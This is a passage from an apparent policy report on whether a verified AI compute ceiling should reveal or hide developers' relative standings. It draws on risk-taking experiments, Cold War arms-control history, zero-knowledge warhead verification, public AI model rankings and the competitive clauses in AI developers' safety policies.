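The evidence on falling behind is weaker, despite the paper's title. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, the player who was ahead was less likely to choose Unsafe. This result is significant in the regression that includes the player's opening move (p = 0.048) but not in the one without it (p = 0.113). A player whose own last move was Unsafe was instead more likely to choose Unsafe when ahead. The percentages below, calculated from the published coefficients, give the chance that a player one step ahead chooses Unsafe, if the same player would have a 50 per cent chance when level.

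| Last moves (own, rival's) | Opening move included | Opening move left out |
|---|---|---|
| Safe, Safe | 43% | 44% |
| Safe, Unsafe | 48% | 49% |
| Unsafe, Safe | 54% | 55% |
| Unsafe, Unsafe | 55% | 56% |

Being ahead seems to have made players more likely to choose Safe if they had just chosen Safe, and more likely to choose Unsafe if they had just chosen Unsafe. The evidence that the effect of a lead depended on the player's own last move is stronger (p = 0.011) than the evidence for an effect of position after two Safe moves. In the simpler regressions, which estimate a single effect of position across all situations, leaders were slightly more likely to choose Unsafe, but the difference was not significant.

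One possible reason is that people who habitually choose Unsafe get ahead by doing so. That would hide any calming effect of a lead, so the mixed results do not rule out such an effect. Fernández Domingos and Han warn against reading the regressions as causal. They also built a simulation that reproduces the broad pattern with four strategies, none of which depends on who is ahead: always Safe, always Unsafe, and two that copy the rival's last move, one opening with Safe and the other with Unsafe.

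The experiment's main limitation for a compute ceiling is that every player could see both sides' moves, earnings, accumulated risk and progress. Without a group that played without seeing the positions, it cannot show that hiding the standings would make play safer. Adapting this game to hide standing while still revealing conduct would also be hard. The gap between two players is half a step for every extra Unsafe move, so anyone who knew the rival's moves could calculate the gap.

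### Risk-taking when people see their rank

Weightlifting offers a cleaner measure of risk. An athlete gets three attempts at each of two lifts and announces a weight before each attempt, while a public board shows how everyone has done so far. A heavier weight scores more, but each extra kilogram lowers the chance of success by about 1.2 percentage points. In *Interim Rank, Risk Taking, and Performance in Dynamic Tournaments*, Genakos and Pagliero (2012) followed 3,763 athletes through the Olympic Games and the world and European championships from 1990 to 2006. They compared each athlete's choices at different ranks within the same competition.

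Athletes in sixth place announced at least 1.8 kg more than they did in first place, which is half the usual increase from one attempt to the next. A simpler method puts the difference between 0.65 and 0.89 kg. Below sixth place the extra risk shrinks, and it disappears somewhere between eleventh and fifteenth, probably because athletes that far down have little chance of catching the leaders. The effect is consistent but not large, since an extra 1.8 kg lowers the chance of a successful lift by only about two percentage points.

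The size of the gaps mattered as well as the order. Athletes announced 1.2 kg more when the rival ahead was close and the rival behind was far away, and 1.2 kg less when the reverse was true. The reduction may not carry over to AI. A weightlifter with a rival close behind can protect a place by choosing a weight that is almost certain to go up, but in the 2013 model a developer has no such safe option, because precautions slow it down.

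Leading also hurt performance. Athletes attempting the same weight were at least 10 percentage points less likely to succeed when ranked first than when ranked sixth, which Genakos and Pagliero attribute to pressure. But every athlete in their data could see the rankings, so the study had no comparison group whose rankings were hidden.

The best evidence that rank information alone makes people take more risk comes from finance. In *Rankings and Risk‐Taking in the Finance Industry*, Kirchler, Lindner and Weitzel (2018) had 657 finance professionals and 432 students make investment decisions. Professionals who were doing badly took more risk when their pay depended on their rank, and also when they merely saw a ranking. Students reacted to rank only when their pay depended on it. The rankings were anonymous and private, according to *Social motives and risk taking in investment decisions*,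 a later paper on the same question, so the professionals were not trying to protect their reputations.

Publicity seems to add little to the effect of falling behind on risk-taking. *Social Status and Risk-Taking in Investment Decisions* (Lindner, Kirchler and colleagues, 2019) tested 330 professionals and 864 students, and announced the winners or losers publicly in some versions of the experiment. The announcements made little difference among professionals, because those who were behind already took more risk without them. If AI developers react the same way, a monitor that privately told each developer its rank would gain little by keeping the rankings out of the press.

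### Contests that hid the scores

Other experiments measure effort, since a developer that learns it is behind may work harder instead of cutting safety.

In *Public Leaderboard Feedback in Innovation Contests* (Hudja, Roberson and Rosokha, 2019), people competed in pairs in ten-round contests. In each round a player could pay $1 to draw a random quality score, which averaged 8, and the player with the best score at the end won $10. Everyone played eight contests with a leaderboard that showed the leading score and eight in which players saw only their own scores.

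In theory, a player who cannot see the rival's score should keep paying for draws until their own best score reaches 12.16. With a leaderboard, the decision depends on the leading score. In the last round, both players should draw if that score is below about 6.4, only the player behind should draw if it is between 6.4 and 18.4, and neither should draw if it is higher. A draw has a one in ten chance of beating 18.4, so at that point it is worth $1 on average, which is what it costs. A high score early in the contest therefore discourages both players when they can see it, whereas a player who cannot see it keeps paying.

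People behaved largely as the theory predicts. When the scores were hidden, they made more draws and the winning scores were higher. When a leaderboard showed the scores, players who were behind worked harder than those in front, though both worked less hard as the leading score rose.

Results from Kaggle, a website that runs data-science competitions, point the other way. *Dynamic Tournament Design* (Lemus and Marshall, 2020) uses data from 57 contests, with an average prize of about $30,000, to estimate the effect of a public leaderboard. It estimates that, compared with having none, the leaderboard increased the number of entries by 21 per cent, mostly from the stronger competitors, and the top score by 1.7 per cent. Lemus and Marshall also ran 44 contests for students, a randomly chosen half of which had a leaderboard. Those contests also had more entries and higher top scores than the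 rest.

The two results can both be right, because a visible score can discourage someone who is far behind and spur on someone who is close. According to Lemus and Marshall, leaderboards increase effort most when each attempt is expensive relative to the prize and when the best competitors' scores vary widely, so that the lead changes hands often. Without a leaderboard, people facing high costs tend to give up too early. Training a large AI model is expensive, so if the lead among developers also changes often, hiding the standings might slow the race, though the comparison with Kaggle is loose.

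Earlier laboratory work is just as divided. Hudja and colleagues review experiments by Kuhnen and Tymula and by Ludwig and Lünser in which feedback led leaders to reduce their effort and followers to increase theirs, while total effort stayed about the same. Fershtman and Gneezy found that people who were behind sometimes dropped out.

Patent-race experiments, in which players invest in research over several stages, have produced conflicting results about what happens as one player pulls ahead. Zizzo, in *Racing with Uncertainty*, tested a well-known economic model of such races and found little support for it. Leaders did not invest more than followers who could still catch up, and a widening gap did not turn the race into a monopoly. Breitmoser, Tan and Zizzo (2010) studied a longer race with several prizes in *Understanding perpetual R&D races* and found that one player usually did settle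 into a lasting lead. In theory, small changes to the rules should have determined whether competition survived, but players reacted to them much less than predicted.

### From players to companies and states

Most participants played for small prizes, £2 in the AI race and $10 in the leaderboard experiment. Two versions of the same game can still be compared when the prizes are small, so the direction of an effect may still be informative. But we should not expect a developer with billions of dollars at stake to shift its choices by the same percentage.

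The choice of participants also matters, because the students in the finance experiments ignored a ranking that affected the professionals. A laboratory study that uses only students could therefore miss the effect. The weightlifters are better stand-ins because their careers depended on the results and their coaches usually chose the weights, so the decisions were not one person's impulse. But a coach and an athlete differ greatly from a company with investors and a safety team, or a government with an army, and none of these experiments tested how such organisations decide.

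The experiments partly support the race models. People who can see that they are narrowly behind often take more risk, and those who are hopelessly behind often do not, which fits the 2013 model, in which the size of the gap matters. Players who answered an Unsafe move with one of their own behaved somewhat like the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's work on pacing, which hold back only while their rivals do.

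But the models also predict that visible standings can make a race safer when competitors do not much mind losing, and these experiments do not test that prediction. In Fernández Domingos and Han's game, a setback for the winner does not harm the loser, so a player who is behind has no reason to let a careful rival win. This is close to full enmity, the case in which the 2013 model most favours secrecy. Weightlifters also lose nothing when a rival drops the bar. Testing the prediction would require a game in which one player's disaster harms both. Progress in each round would have to depend partly on luck, so that players could not infer the score from a rival's moves, and only half of the pairs would see the score.

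## Arms control and past weapons races

In past weapons races, governments sometimes knew how far a rival had got and sometimes guessed. Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their race model with three cases: the missile gap, Sputnik and South Africa's secret nuclear weapons. They chose these cases to show how the model works, and other accounts of the missile gap and Sputnik fit the model less well.

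During the Cold War, diplomats argued for years over how much access inspectors should have. Physicists later found a way to confirm that a warhead is genuine without learning how it is built.

### The missile gap

In the late 1950s many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs). The Soviets had announced a successful test in August 1957, and Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were turning out missiles like sausages. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that this belief drove the United States to expand its arsenal rapidly, to more than 1,000 ICBMs by 1965, and that this might not have happened if the real numbers had been public.

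Nobody in Washington had reliable estimates of Soviet weapons. Bird and Bird, in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a study published by the CIA, blame this on Soviet secrecy and boasting, poor intelligence and biased analysis. The highest forecasts came from the US Air Force, which stood to gain the most funding from Congress if the Soviet threat looked large.

| Source | Soviet ICBMs or launchers, 1961 |
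|---|---|
| Air Force forecast, 1960 | about 200 |
| Army and Navy forecast, 1960 | about 50 |
| Joint intelligence estimate, September 1961 | 10 to 25 |
| Air Force dissent from that estimate | about 50 |
| Emery-Xu and colleagues | 4 |

The United States had 40 missiles by then. Bird and Bird conclude that the gap favoured America by 1961 and probably as early as 1959. Satellites resolved the question, and the first fully successful one, in August 1960, brought back more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 spy plane flights. The joint estimate of September 1961, printed in the Office of the Historian's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), put the Soviet force at 10 to 25 launchers. The previous estimate was 140 to 200, according to the military history site Weapons and Warfare.

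Ignorance fed the build-up, but it is less clear that disclosure would have stopped it, because the United States kept building after it learned it was ahead. Ball, in his history of the Kennedy administration's missile programme, dates the main decisions to between 1961 and 1964. Reeves, in *Missile Gaps and Other Broken Promises*, recounts that in October 1961 a Pentagon official told businessmen in Virginia how large the American arsenal was, in a speech meant for Khrushchev. Kennedy, who had campaigned on the danger of being behind, then promised to do whatever it took to "protect our lead". The better figures did have some moderating effect. Bird and Bird say they gave the government its first sound basis in over seven years for deciding which weapons to buy. According to a draft paper in the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1968), the earlier estimates contributed to the crisis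 but did not cause it.

The model also leaves out the most likely reason for Soviet restraint. According to the 1961 estimate, the first Soviet ICBM was cumbersome, and Moscow had decided to build only a few while it worked on a better one. Emery-Xu and colleagues instead say that Soviet leaders went slowly because they knew they were ahead. They also do not show that the American build-up was careless. They call it risky, but their evidence is the number of missiles, while the model is about precautions.

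The missile gap episode supports verifying a limit more than it supports publishing totals. Suppose the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed to stop at 50 ICBMs each, and a trusted inspector had announced only that the Soviet Union was below that number. Washington would have known that the forecast of 200 was wrong, but not that the true figure was 4. Khrushchev could still have exaggerated his arsenal, but only up to 50 missiles. A verified compute ceiling would similarly limit how much training compute a developer could fear its rivals were using.

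The inspector in this example would have had a hard job. As Bird and Bird point out, American intelligence had to prove that there were no large missile forces anywhere in the Soviet Union, which required full coverage of every possible site. Even in September 1961, the analysts claimed good coverage of only a little over half of the most likely areas.

### Sputnik and South Africa

The Soviet Union launched the first satellite, Sputnik, in October 1957. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, this surprised American policymakers, and President Eisenhower gave new priority to a satellite programme he had let drift. Because the United States was a close second, launching its own satellite four months later, this is the dangerous case in their model.

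The CIA had kept Eisenhower informed about Soviet missiles for years and had warned him that a satellite was coming, according to *Sputnik and US Intelligence* (Ryan and Keeley, 2017). Sputnik surprised the American public, partly because people did not know how much work was under way in their own country. If this account is right, Sputnik sped up the American programme mainly by creating political pressure, and more openness about American progress might have reduced the alarm. A compute monitor that reported rivals' positions only to governments or chief executives would not have the same effect as a satellite that was in the news.

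Sputnik and the missile gap both grew out of the Soviet launches of 1957, so they are also not independent pieces of evidence. Bird and Bird describe a single reaction to them, which included new science programmes, student grants, and money for about a dozen strategic weapons projects at once. The Soviets had shown that they could build a large rocket but not how many they had. Americans guessed the rest, so it is hard to say whether knowledge or ignorance did more to speed up the race.

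South Africa successfully concealed its nuclear weapons program. It began work in 1971, assembled its first weapon in 1979 and had six by 1990, before dismantling them. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that secrecy prevented a race because rivals did not know how far behind they were.

This is the weakest of the three cases because it rests on the absence of a race, which may have had other causes. The United States and the Soviet Union already had vast arsenals and had no need to race South Africa. In the model, an enormous gap discourages a race even when everyone can see it. The secrecy was also incomplete, since the United States was suspicious enough to stop selling South Africa nuclear fuel. Showing that secrecy prevented a race would require a rival that could have built a bomb and would have done so if it had known about South Africa's program.

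The wartime race for the first atomic bomb bears more directly on safety, the model's main subject. The United States did not know how little progress Germany had made, and Albert Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known the Germans would fail. The physicist Edward Teller had worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere and had urged delay. His colleagues showed this was improbable, but Emery-Xu and colleagues report that some worry lasted until after the first test. Overestimating Germany gave the United States a reason to press on despite a possible disaster.

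### Three inspections or seven

The clearest dispute over what an inspector might see arose in the talks on a nuclear test ban. Instruments could detect an underground explosion from far away but could not always distinguish it from an earthquake. The United States therefore wanted to send inspectors to the sites of suspicious tremors, but the Soviets saw these visits as a chance to spy. One American participant recalls in an oral history (ADST, 2016) that the United States would accept no plan without the visits.

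In August 1960 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year and the United States suggested 20, according to Time's *Test Ban Chronology*. The Soviets withdrew their offer the next year, saying that the West wanted to send in "NATO spies". In a letter to Kennedy on 19 December 1962, Khrushchev again agreed to inspections, but only two or three, according to the Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*. By February 1963 the United States had lowered its demand to seven. In April, the newspaper report *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban* described a compromise of 30 inspections over seven years, or slightly more than four a year, which also failed.

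Neither the three inspections a year that Moscow offered nor the seven that Washington asked for could have given certainty. Suppose that instruments recorded 70 ambiguous tremors in a year and one of them was a secret test. Inspectors who chose at random would find it 4 per cent of the time with three visits and 10 per cent of the time with seven. They would do better by choosing the most suspicious tremors, and a modest chance of being caught might deter a cheat. But neither side arrived at its number through a calculation of this kind. Kennedy's officials disagreed about how many visits they needed, according to the Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII*. The Harvard Crimson's *Towards a Test Ban* noted in March 1963 that Washington had more or less conceded that it could manage with few inspections by asking for only seven, and that Moscow's offer of three showed it could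 accept some.

The 1963 Limited Test Ban Treaty banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground. Excluding underground tests removed the need for on-site inspections, as the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* explains, and this let the negotiators reach agreement. An AI agreement could similarly limit only training in data centres large enough for outsiders to find, but a developer could then move its work to smaller ones.

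### Measuring a warhead without seeing it

Under most nuclear treaties, inspectors counted missiles, bombers and submarines but avoided the harder problem of checking the warheads themselves, partly because doing so might expose classified information, as Princeton Alumni Weekly explains. Inspectors did sometimes use radiation to identify a missile. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, which had the same first stage, and inspectors told them apart by their neutron signatures, according to Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* (2026).

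A detailed radiation measurement of a warhead would show an inspector more than its type. It would also reveal something about the design, because the radiation depends on the materials inside and how they are arranged. An *information barrier* is a device meant to prevent this. The host, the country that owns the warhead, brings it to the device in a closed container. A detector records the radiation, and a computer inside a sealed box checks the reading against a rule that both sides have agreed on. The rule might be that the container must hold more than a certain mass of plutonium, or that its reading must match that of a known warhead. The device then lights a green or red lamp to show the inspector whether the rule is met, without revealing the reading.

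Both sides have to trust the box. The host worries that it secretly stores or transmits the measurement, while the inspector worries that someone has rigged it to show a green light whatever is in the container. Each side will therefore suspect a box the other built. They could design it together, but a computer has many places to hide a change, and the host may not let the inspector take the box away for examination after it has measured a real warhead. Glaser, Barak and Goldston warn in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* that these devices make inspections much more complicated and could lower confidence in a future treaty.

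### The blank image

Barak, Glaser and Goldston (2014), in *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification*, proposed a method that doesn't need the trusted computer. It extends to physical objects an idea that cryptographers developed in the 1980s, the zero-knowledge proof, which convinces someone that a claim is true without revealing anything else. Their method arranges the measurement so that nobody records the secret, so nobody has to hide it afterwards.

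The inspector wants to know whether a test item is the same as a reference item that both sides accept as a real warhead. A source of fast neutrons stands on one side of each item and a set of detectors on the other. The detectors contain tiny droplets, which turn into visible bubbles when neutrons hit them. Normally the pattern of bubbles would form an image of the warhead's interior, much like an X-ray. The slides of Glaser and Goldston (2015) show how the procedure avoids this:

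1. The host secretly loads two sets of detectors with bubbles in advance. The bubbles form a negative of the image that the reference item would produce.
2. The inspector chooses at random which set to use with which item.
3. The source sends neutrons through each item, and these add new bubbles to the ones already there.
4. The inspector counts the total at each point.

In the simulations, 5,000 neutrons would register at every point if nothing stood in the way. Perhaps only 1,200 register behind a thick part of the warhead, so the host loads 3,800 bubbles there in advance. Behind a thin part, 4,000 might register, so the host loads 1,000. The total is 5,000 in both places. If the test item is genuine, the inspector sees the same count everywhere, apart from random variation of about 70 (the square root of 5,000), and this blank image contains no information about the design. The host can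 also vary the loading at random so that even the size of the variation reveals nothing.

With a fake, the image is no longer blank. If someone has removed material from the thick part and 1,500 neutrons get through instead of 1,200, the total there is 5,300 instead of the expected 5,000. That difference is more than four times the usual variation.

The inspector's random choice of which detectors to use on which item stops the host from cheating when it loads them in advance. A host with a fake warhead could load one set of detectors to match the real warhead and the other to match the fake. Both images would be blank if the inspector paired each set with its matching item, but half the time the inspector will swap the sets and neither image will be blank. If the host loads both sets the same way, at least one item will fail whatever the inspector chooses. A cheat survives each round with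 a probability of at most one half, and five rounds with a probability of at most about 3 per cent. Glaser and Goldston round the inspector's confidence to 50 per cent after one round and 95 per cent after five. Extra rounds increase that confidence without revealing any more about the warhead.

The method still requires some trust. The host has to keep the inspector from seeing the detectors before the neutrons arrive, because the negative is as revealing as the image. If the host makes an honest mistake in aligning the warhead, the resulting pattern could reveal secret information. The inspector also learns only that two objects match, so the reference must be a real warhead. An inspector might take the reference from a randomly chosen missile on duty, since keeping a dummy there would be a serious risk for a country. The inspector can examine the used detectors freely, unlike the computer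 in an information barrier, because an honest host's blank image contains no secrets.

The 2014 results came from computer simulations of warheads with material removed. Two years later, Sébastien Philippe and colleagues tested the method on physical objects in a laboratory, in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016). Their bubble detectors, which use no electronics, could confirm that two objects were identical without revealing their shape or composition. The test objects were not warheads, and inspectors have yet to use the method under a treaty.

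### The case that better checks make agreement harder

Mark Daley, chief AI officer at Western University in Canada, doubts that better instruments will be enough (*Proving the Negative*, War on the Rocks, August 2026). He imagines an agreement in which the United States and China must each declare any training run above a set amount of compute and let the other monitor it. This agreement would give warning of large runs without capping them, so it would require less of the two countries than a ceiling would.

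To check that a declared run stayed within its limits, a monitor might ask for chip inventories, records of how busy the chips were, network traffic and details of the training. Daley points out that the same data would show how quickly a country can mobilise its computing, where the bottlenecks are, and which sites do national security work. Reducing the data to brief reports would help, but their timing could still reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments. An adversary could combine the reports with satellite images, power consumption and hiring records, and could store everything until it had better AI to analyse it.

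Each side will therefore hold data back, leaving doubt about whether the other is cheating. Domestic opponents of the agreement will use that doubt to demand stricter checks, which expose more. Daley thinks AI makes this cycle worse, because better analysis helps the monitor both catch cheats and spy. He draws a parallel with the nuclear test ban. A country could muffle an underground explosion by setting it off in a large cavity, which was physically possible but difficult. Opponents of the ban assumed the conditions most favourable to a cheat and treated any remaining chance of success as a reason to reject the treaty.

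If a small lead will not last, both sides gain from warning of what the other is doing. But if a large enough lead brings a lasting advantage, the country in front has no reason to warn its rival, and Daley concludes that it would not sign a monitoring agreement. A ceiling would appeal to it even less, because it would have to stop as well as be monitored.

The warhead comparison is the best answer to the first part of this argument. It raises the inspector's confidence from 50 to 95 per cent while showing only a uniform count, whereas Daley assumes that an inspector must usually see more to become more confident. A similar check on compute would not drive the cycle in the same way. Daley accepts that a well-designed zero-knowledge protocol can limit what its own messages reveal, but he still worries that a rival will combine them with other intelligence. Rivals already have satellites and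 hiring records, with or without an agreement, so the risk depends on how much the check adds to them. A single check at a fixed date would add little, while frequent reports that followed the schedule of a training run would add more.

The leader can also have reasons to accept verification, though in fewer cases. *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda, with James McKeon, 2026) argues that governments unsure of a rival's capabilities plan for the worst, at great expense. The United States was ahead in missiles around 1960 but spent heavily because it thought it was behind. A leader in that position would gain from verification, as would one that feared an accident in a rival's laboratory, like the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's models. Neither reason would persuade a leader that was sure of its lead, expected it to be permanent and did not fear an accident, and Daley is right that verification can't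 create an interest in restraint where there is none.

Panda and McKeon also think that politics has obstructed nuclear verification more than technology has. *Kein Wille, keine Kontrolle* ("No will, no control"), an essay in the German IPG-Journal, argues the same about AI. It notes that even New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, allowed only partial inspections before it expired in February 2026. Both governments had accepted some remaining doubt. Daley likewise wants the two sides to test in advance what each monitoring method can detect and what it leaks, and to publish the remaining uncertainty, so that opponents cannot invent a new objection whenever agreement is close. Scientists did such joint testing for the comprehensive nuclear test ban of the 1990s, but it took two decades.

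### Where the comparison with nuclear weapons fails

A warhead stays the same, so an inspector can compare it with another of its kind. A training run has no such reference copy. Two runs can differ in every detail and both be legal, so the verifier needs to check whether total compute is below a limit. This is closer to the older information barrier, which could test whether a container held more than a set mass of plutonium, than to the blank-image comparison. A developer can also divide a run among several data centres or companies, move it abroad halfway through, or describe it as something else. The warhead comparison tests only the item presented and cannot detect items the host has kept elsewhere. That gap is much wider for compute, because chips used for permitted work can train a forbidden model later the same day.

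The physical side of AI is more encouraging for verification. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, notes that the largest training runs need huge, expensive and visible sites, and that many steps in making advanced chips depend on only one to three companies. By comparison, goods on nuclear export control lists have between 6 and 59 manufacturers each. A compute ceiling concerns chips and electricity, which can be measured. Help Net Security's objection that a model's code gives off no signal like a neutron applies instead to checking what a model will do. The National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, makes the more basic objection that the arms control method of counting and capping weapons was never designed for a general-purpose technology like AI.

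The nuclear treaties also protected a different secret, the design of warheads, while each side's standing was largely in the open. Under New START the two sides exchanged data on their forces, and Emery-Xu and colleagues note that the size of most nuclear powers' stockpiles is public. Even with the blank image, anyone present could count how many warheads had passed. Under a compute ceiling, the total itself has to stay secret. Nuclear inspectors have shown that they can confirm facts about an object whose design they may not see, but they have little experience of confirming that a rival is under a limit without learning by how much.

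Publishing totals was also easier for the superpowers than it would be for AI developers. Daley observes that some nuclear agreements depended on both sides accepting rough equality, which they could do because each could destroy the other regardless of the exact numbers. A country that expects the winner of an AI race to keep its advantage permanently does not have that reason to accept rough equality.

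## What AI developers already know about each other

AI developers already know a good deal about each other, and a compliance check can leak only what they don't know. Companies sell access to their models, independent groups test new models soon after release, and reporters track what the companies earn and build. But these sources mostly cover finished products, so rivals learn much less about how much compute a developer used, how efficient its methods are, and what it is training now.

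### Products are easy to rank

The research group Epoch AI combines results from many tests into one score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 held first place for roughly a year after its release in March 2023, and no model since has led for as long, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the top model changed 17 times between February 2024 and mid-2026, and that the median stay at the top was about seven weeks. That count includes times when a company overtook its own model. Globaia, which charts the same index, counts 12 changes between companies since GPT-4.

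Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all released new flagship models between 9 and 18 November 2026, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, passing Google's Gemini 4 Carbon (PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*). On the day OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, the programmer Simon Willison wrote that it was not scoring quite as high as Fable on various benchmarks (Willison, 2026).

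Outsiders can also estimate how far other developers trail the leaders. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. Models that anyone can download have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026. DeepSeek said in April that its V4 model was three to six months behind the leaders, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026).

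It is harder to tell which of the leaders is in front. The best score on Epoch's index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so seven weeks of progress is worth just under two points. The uncertainty in a single score is about as large, as three successive leaders in Epoch AI's data illustrate:

| Model | Released | Score | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 (OpenAI) | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9 to 143.7 |
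| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | March 2025 | 144.6 | 142.6 to 147.3 |
| o3 (OpenAI) | April 2025 | 147.1 | 145.3 to 148.5 |

Each model's interval overlaps with the next one's. Epoch AI also warns that developers can tune models to do well on particular tests, and that scores may shift as new results come in. Developers can therefore see that they are close without being sure who leads. In the 2013 race model, developers that know they are nearly level take the fewest precautions. If developers already know from the public rankings that they are close, hiding their compute totals will not remove the danger.

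Public information about a developer's resources is less precise. Outsiders estimate how much electricity a data centre can draw and, from that, roughly how many chips it holds. If an H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling, a 100-megawatt site can run about 70,000 of them. At 40 per cent utilisation, those chips could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in six weeks, but the developer might instead use them to serve customers or run small experiments. Similarly, reported revenue indicates what a company can afford but does not show what it is training.

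Leaks are sometimes more specific. In July 2026, comments to investors by DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, became public. He said he needed 200,000 of Huawei's 950 chips to train a frontier model but could get only 16,000, according to Transformer's *DeepSeek's boss made the case for export controls*. A rival could learn more about DeepSeek's next large run from these comments than from any benchmark.

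### What the rankings leave out

The training compute of most closed models is still secret. One of Epoch AI's tables lists training compute but has no figure for Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, released in May 2026.

Public test scores make such a figure more revealing. Suppose that Birch and Dogwood, which used 6 × 10²⁵ and 9.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, have models with equal scores. A rival cannot tell from the scores alone how either company achieved them. If it also learns the two totals, it can work out that Birch needed 39 per cent less compute and so probably has better algorithms, data or post-training. The length of Birch's lead depends on how fast methods improve. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of performance falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. At those rates, Birch's lead would be between about six weeks and five months.

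Rankings also miss unreleased models. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by a model that outsiders could not use. Its rivals learned that the model existed and could do research mathematics, but not how much compute had gone into it or when OpenAI had built it. OpenAI also chose what to publish. A company that publishes only its successes may seem further ahead than it is, as the Soviet Union did when Khrushchev boasted about its missiles.

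A month later OpenAI came closer to disclosing its actual standing when its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published internal scores for its base models in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Base models have been through pre-training but not the later refinements. The scores are logarithms of perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next token, and lower is better. A model with a perplexity of 2 is as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, while recent models score below 0.8. If these are natural logarithms, the perplexities are about 2.7 for GPT-3.5, about 2.5 for GPT-4 and below about 2.2 for recent models.

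In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi Mowshowitz points out that the scores differed little between the base models of GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. Rivals could not have seen this from product rankings. He infers that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from post-training and the shift to reasoning models. Pre-training then improved quickly from GPT-5.3 to GPT-6.2, and the graph shows a further gap to an unreleased internal model. This would help a rival decide whether to use its chips for pre-training or reinforcement learning.

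Pachocki acknowledged that publishing OpenAI's internal pretraining metrics "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand" but thought shared safety measures were more urgent. He wants developers to agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and to exceed them only once they can monitor their models well enough. AI companies usually keep these metrics as trade secrets, and no comparable figures are available from other laboratories, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*.

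According to HeadTopics' Japanese article *OpenAIがAIの進化を測る内部指標「パープレキシティ」を公開*, Microsoft tested its own base model on OpenAI's evaluation data and gave one score, 0.819, which is close to that of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. Any rival with access to the same data could make this comparison without publishing the result. But the comparison would be rough, because companies train on different data and divide text into tokens differently, and Microsoft's AI chief says that their scores are not directly comparable (PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*).

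OpenAI's decision weakens the case for secrecy a little, because a leading developer thought some openness about its standing was worth the drawbacks. But the company made that choice itself, and it did not publish its training compute with the scores. A compliance system that exposed compute totals would take the choice away from every developer.

### Safety policies that depend on rivals

The best public evidence that developers might act on their standing is in their own safety policies.

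Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy committed it to putting safeguards in place regardless of what other developers did. It dropped that approach in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026). If one company paused while others carried on, Anthropic argued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The new policy has separate commitments for different competitive situations, and two of them can require a delay:

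- If Anthropic has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop one, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This commitment lasts "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".
- If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make a strong safety argument, it will delay as needed until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

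Both commitments remain in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July. A model counts as "highly capable" if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI is doing so much of the research that progress has doubled in speed and seems likely to accelerate further.

The first commitment resembles the 2013 model with public knowledge, in which a leader can take more safety precautions the further ahead it is. The commitment could not work under perfect secrecy, because Anthropic could never have clear evidence that it was ahead. Anthropic expects that in many cases it "will not have enough information" to know which situation applies. To keep the commitment, it would need to know that no rival was close to a highly capable model, but it would not need anyone's FLOP count. The second commitment depends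 mainly on rivals' conduct, so a trustworthy report on their safeguards would be more useful than a ranking of developers.

A publicly announced delay under the first commitment would also reveal to rivals that Anthropic believed it had a significant lead. If Anthropic later resumed, they would have to guess whether it had solved its safety problem or lost its lead.

OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* allowed the company to relax its safeguards if another developer built or released a system with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to "rigorously confirm" that this had happened. It would also have to judge that relaxing its safeguards did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective than the other AI developer". Fortune (2025) reported that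 critics objected to the clause.

OpenAI's announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), refers only to systems that a rival releases. The framework itself also covers systems that a rival has developed but not released, which OpenAI would find much harder to confirm. In either case, OpenAI would need to know about the rival's capabilities and safeguards, not its training compute. The clause may not last. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

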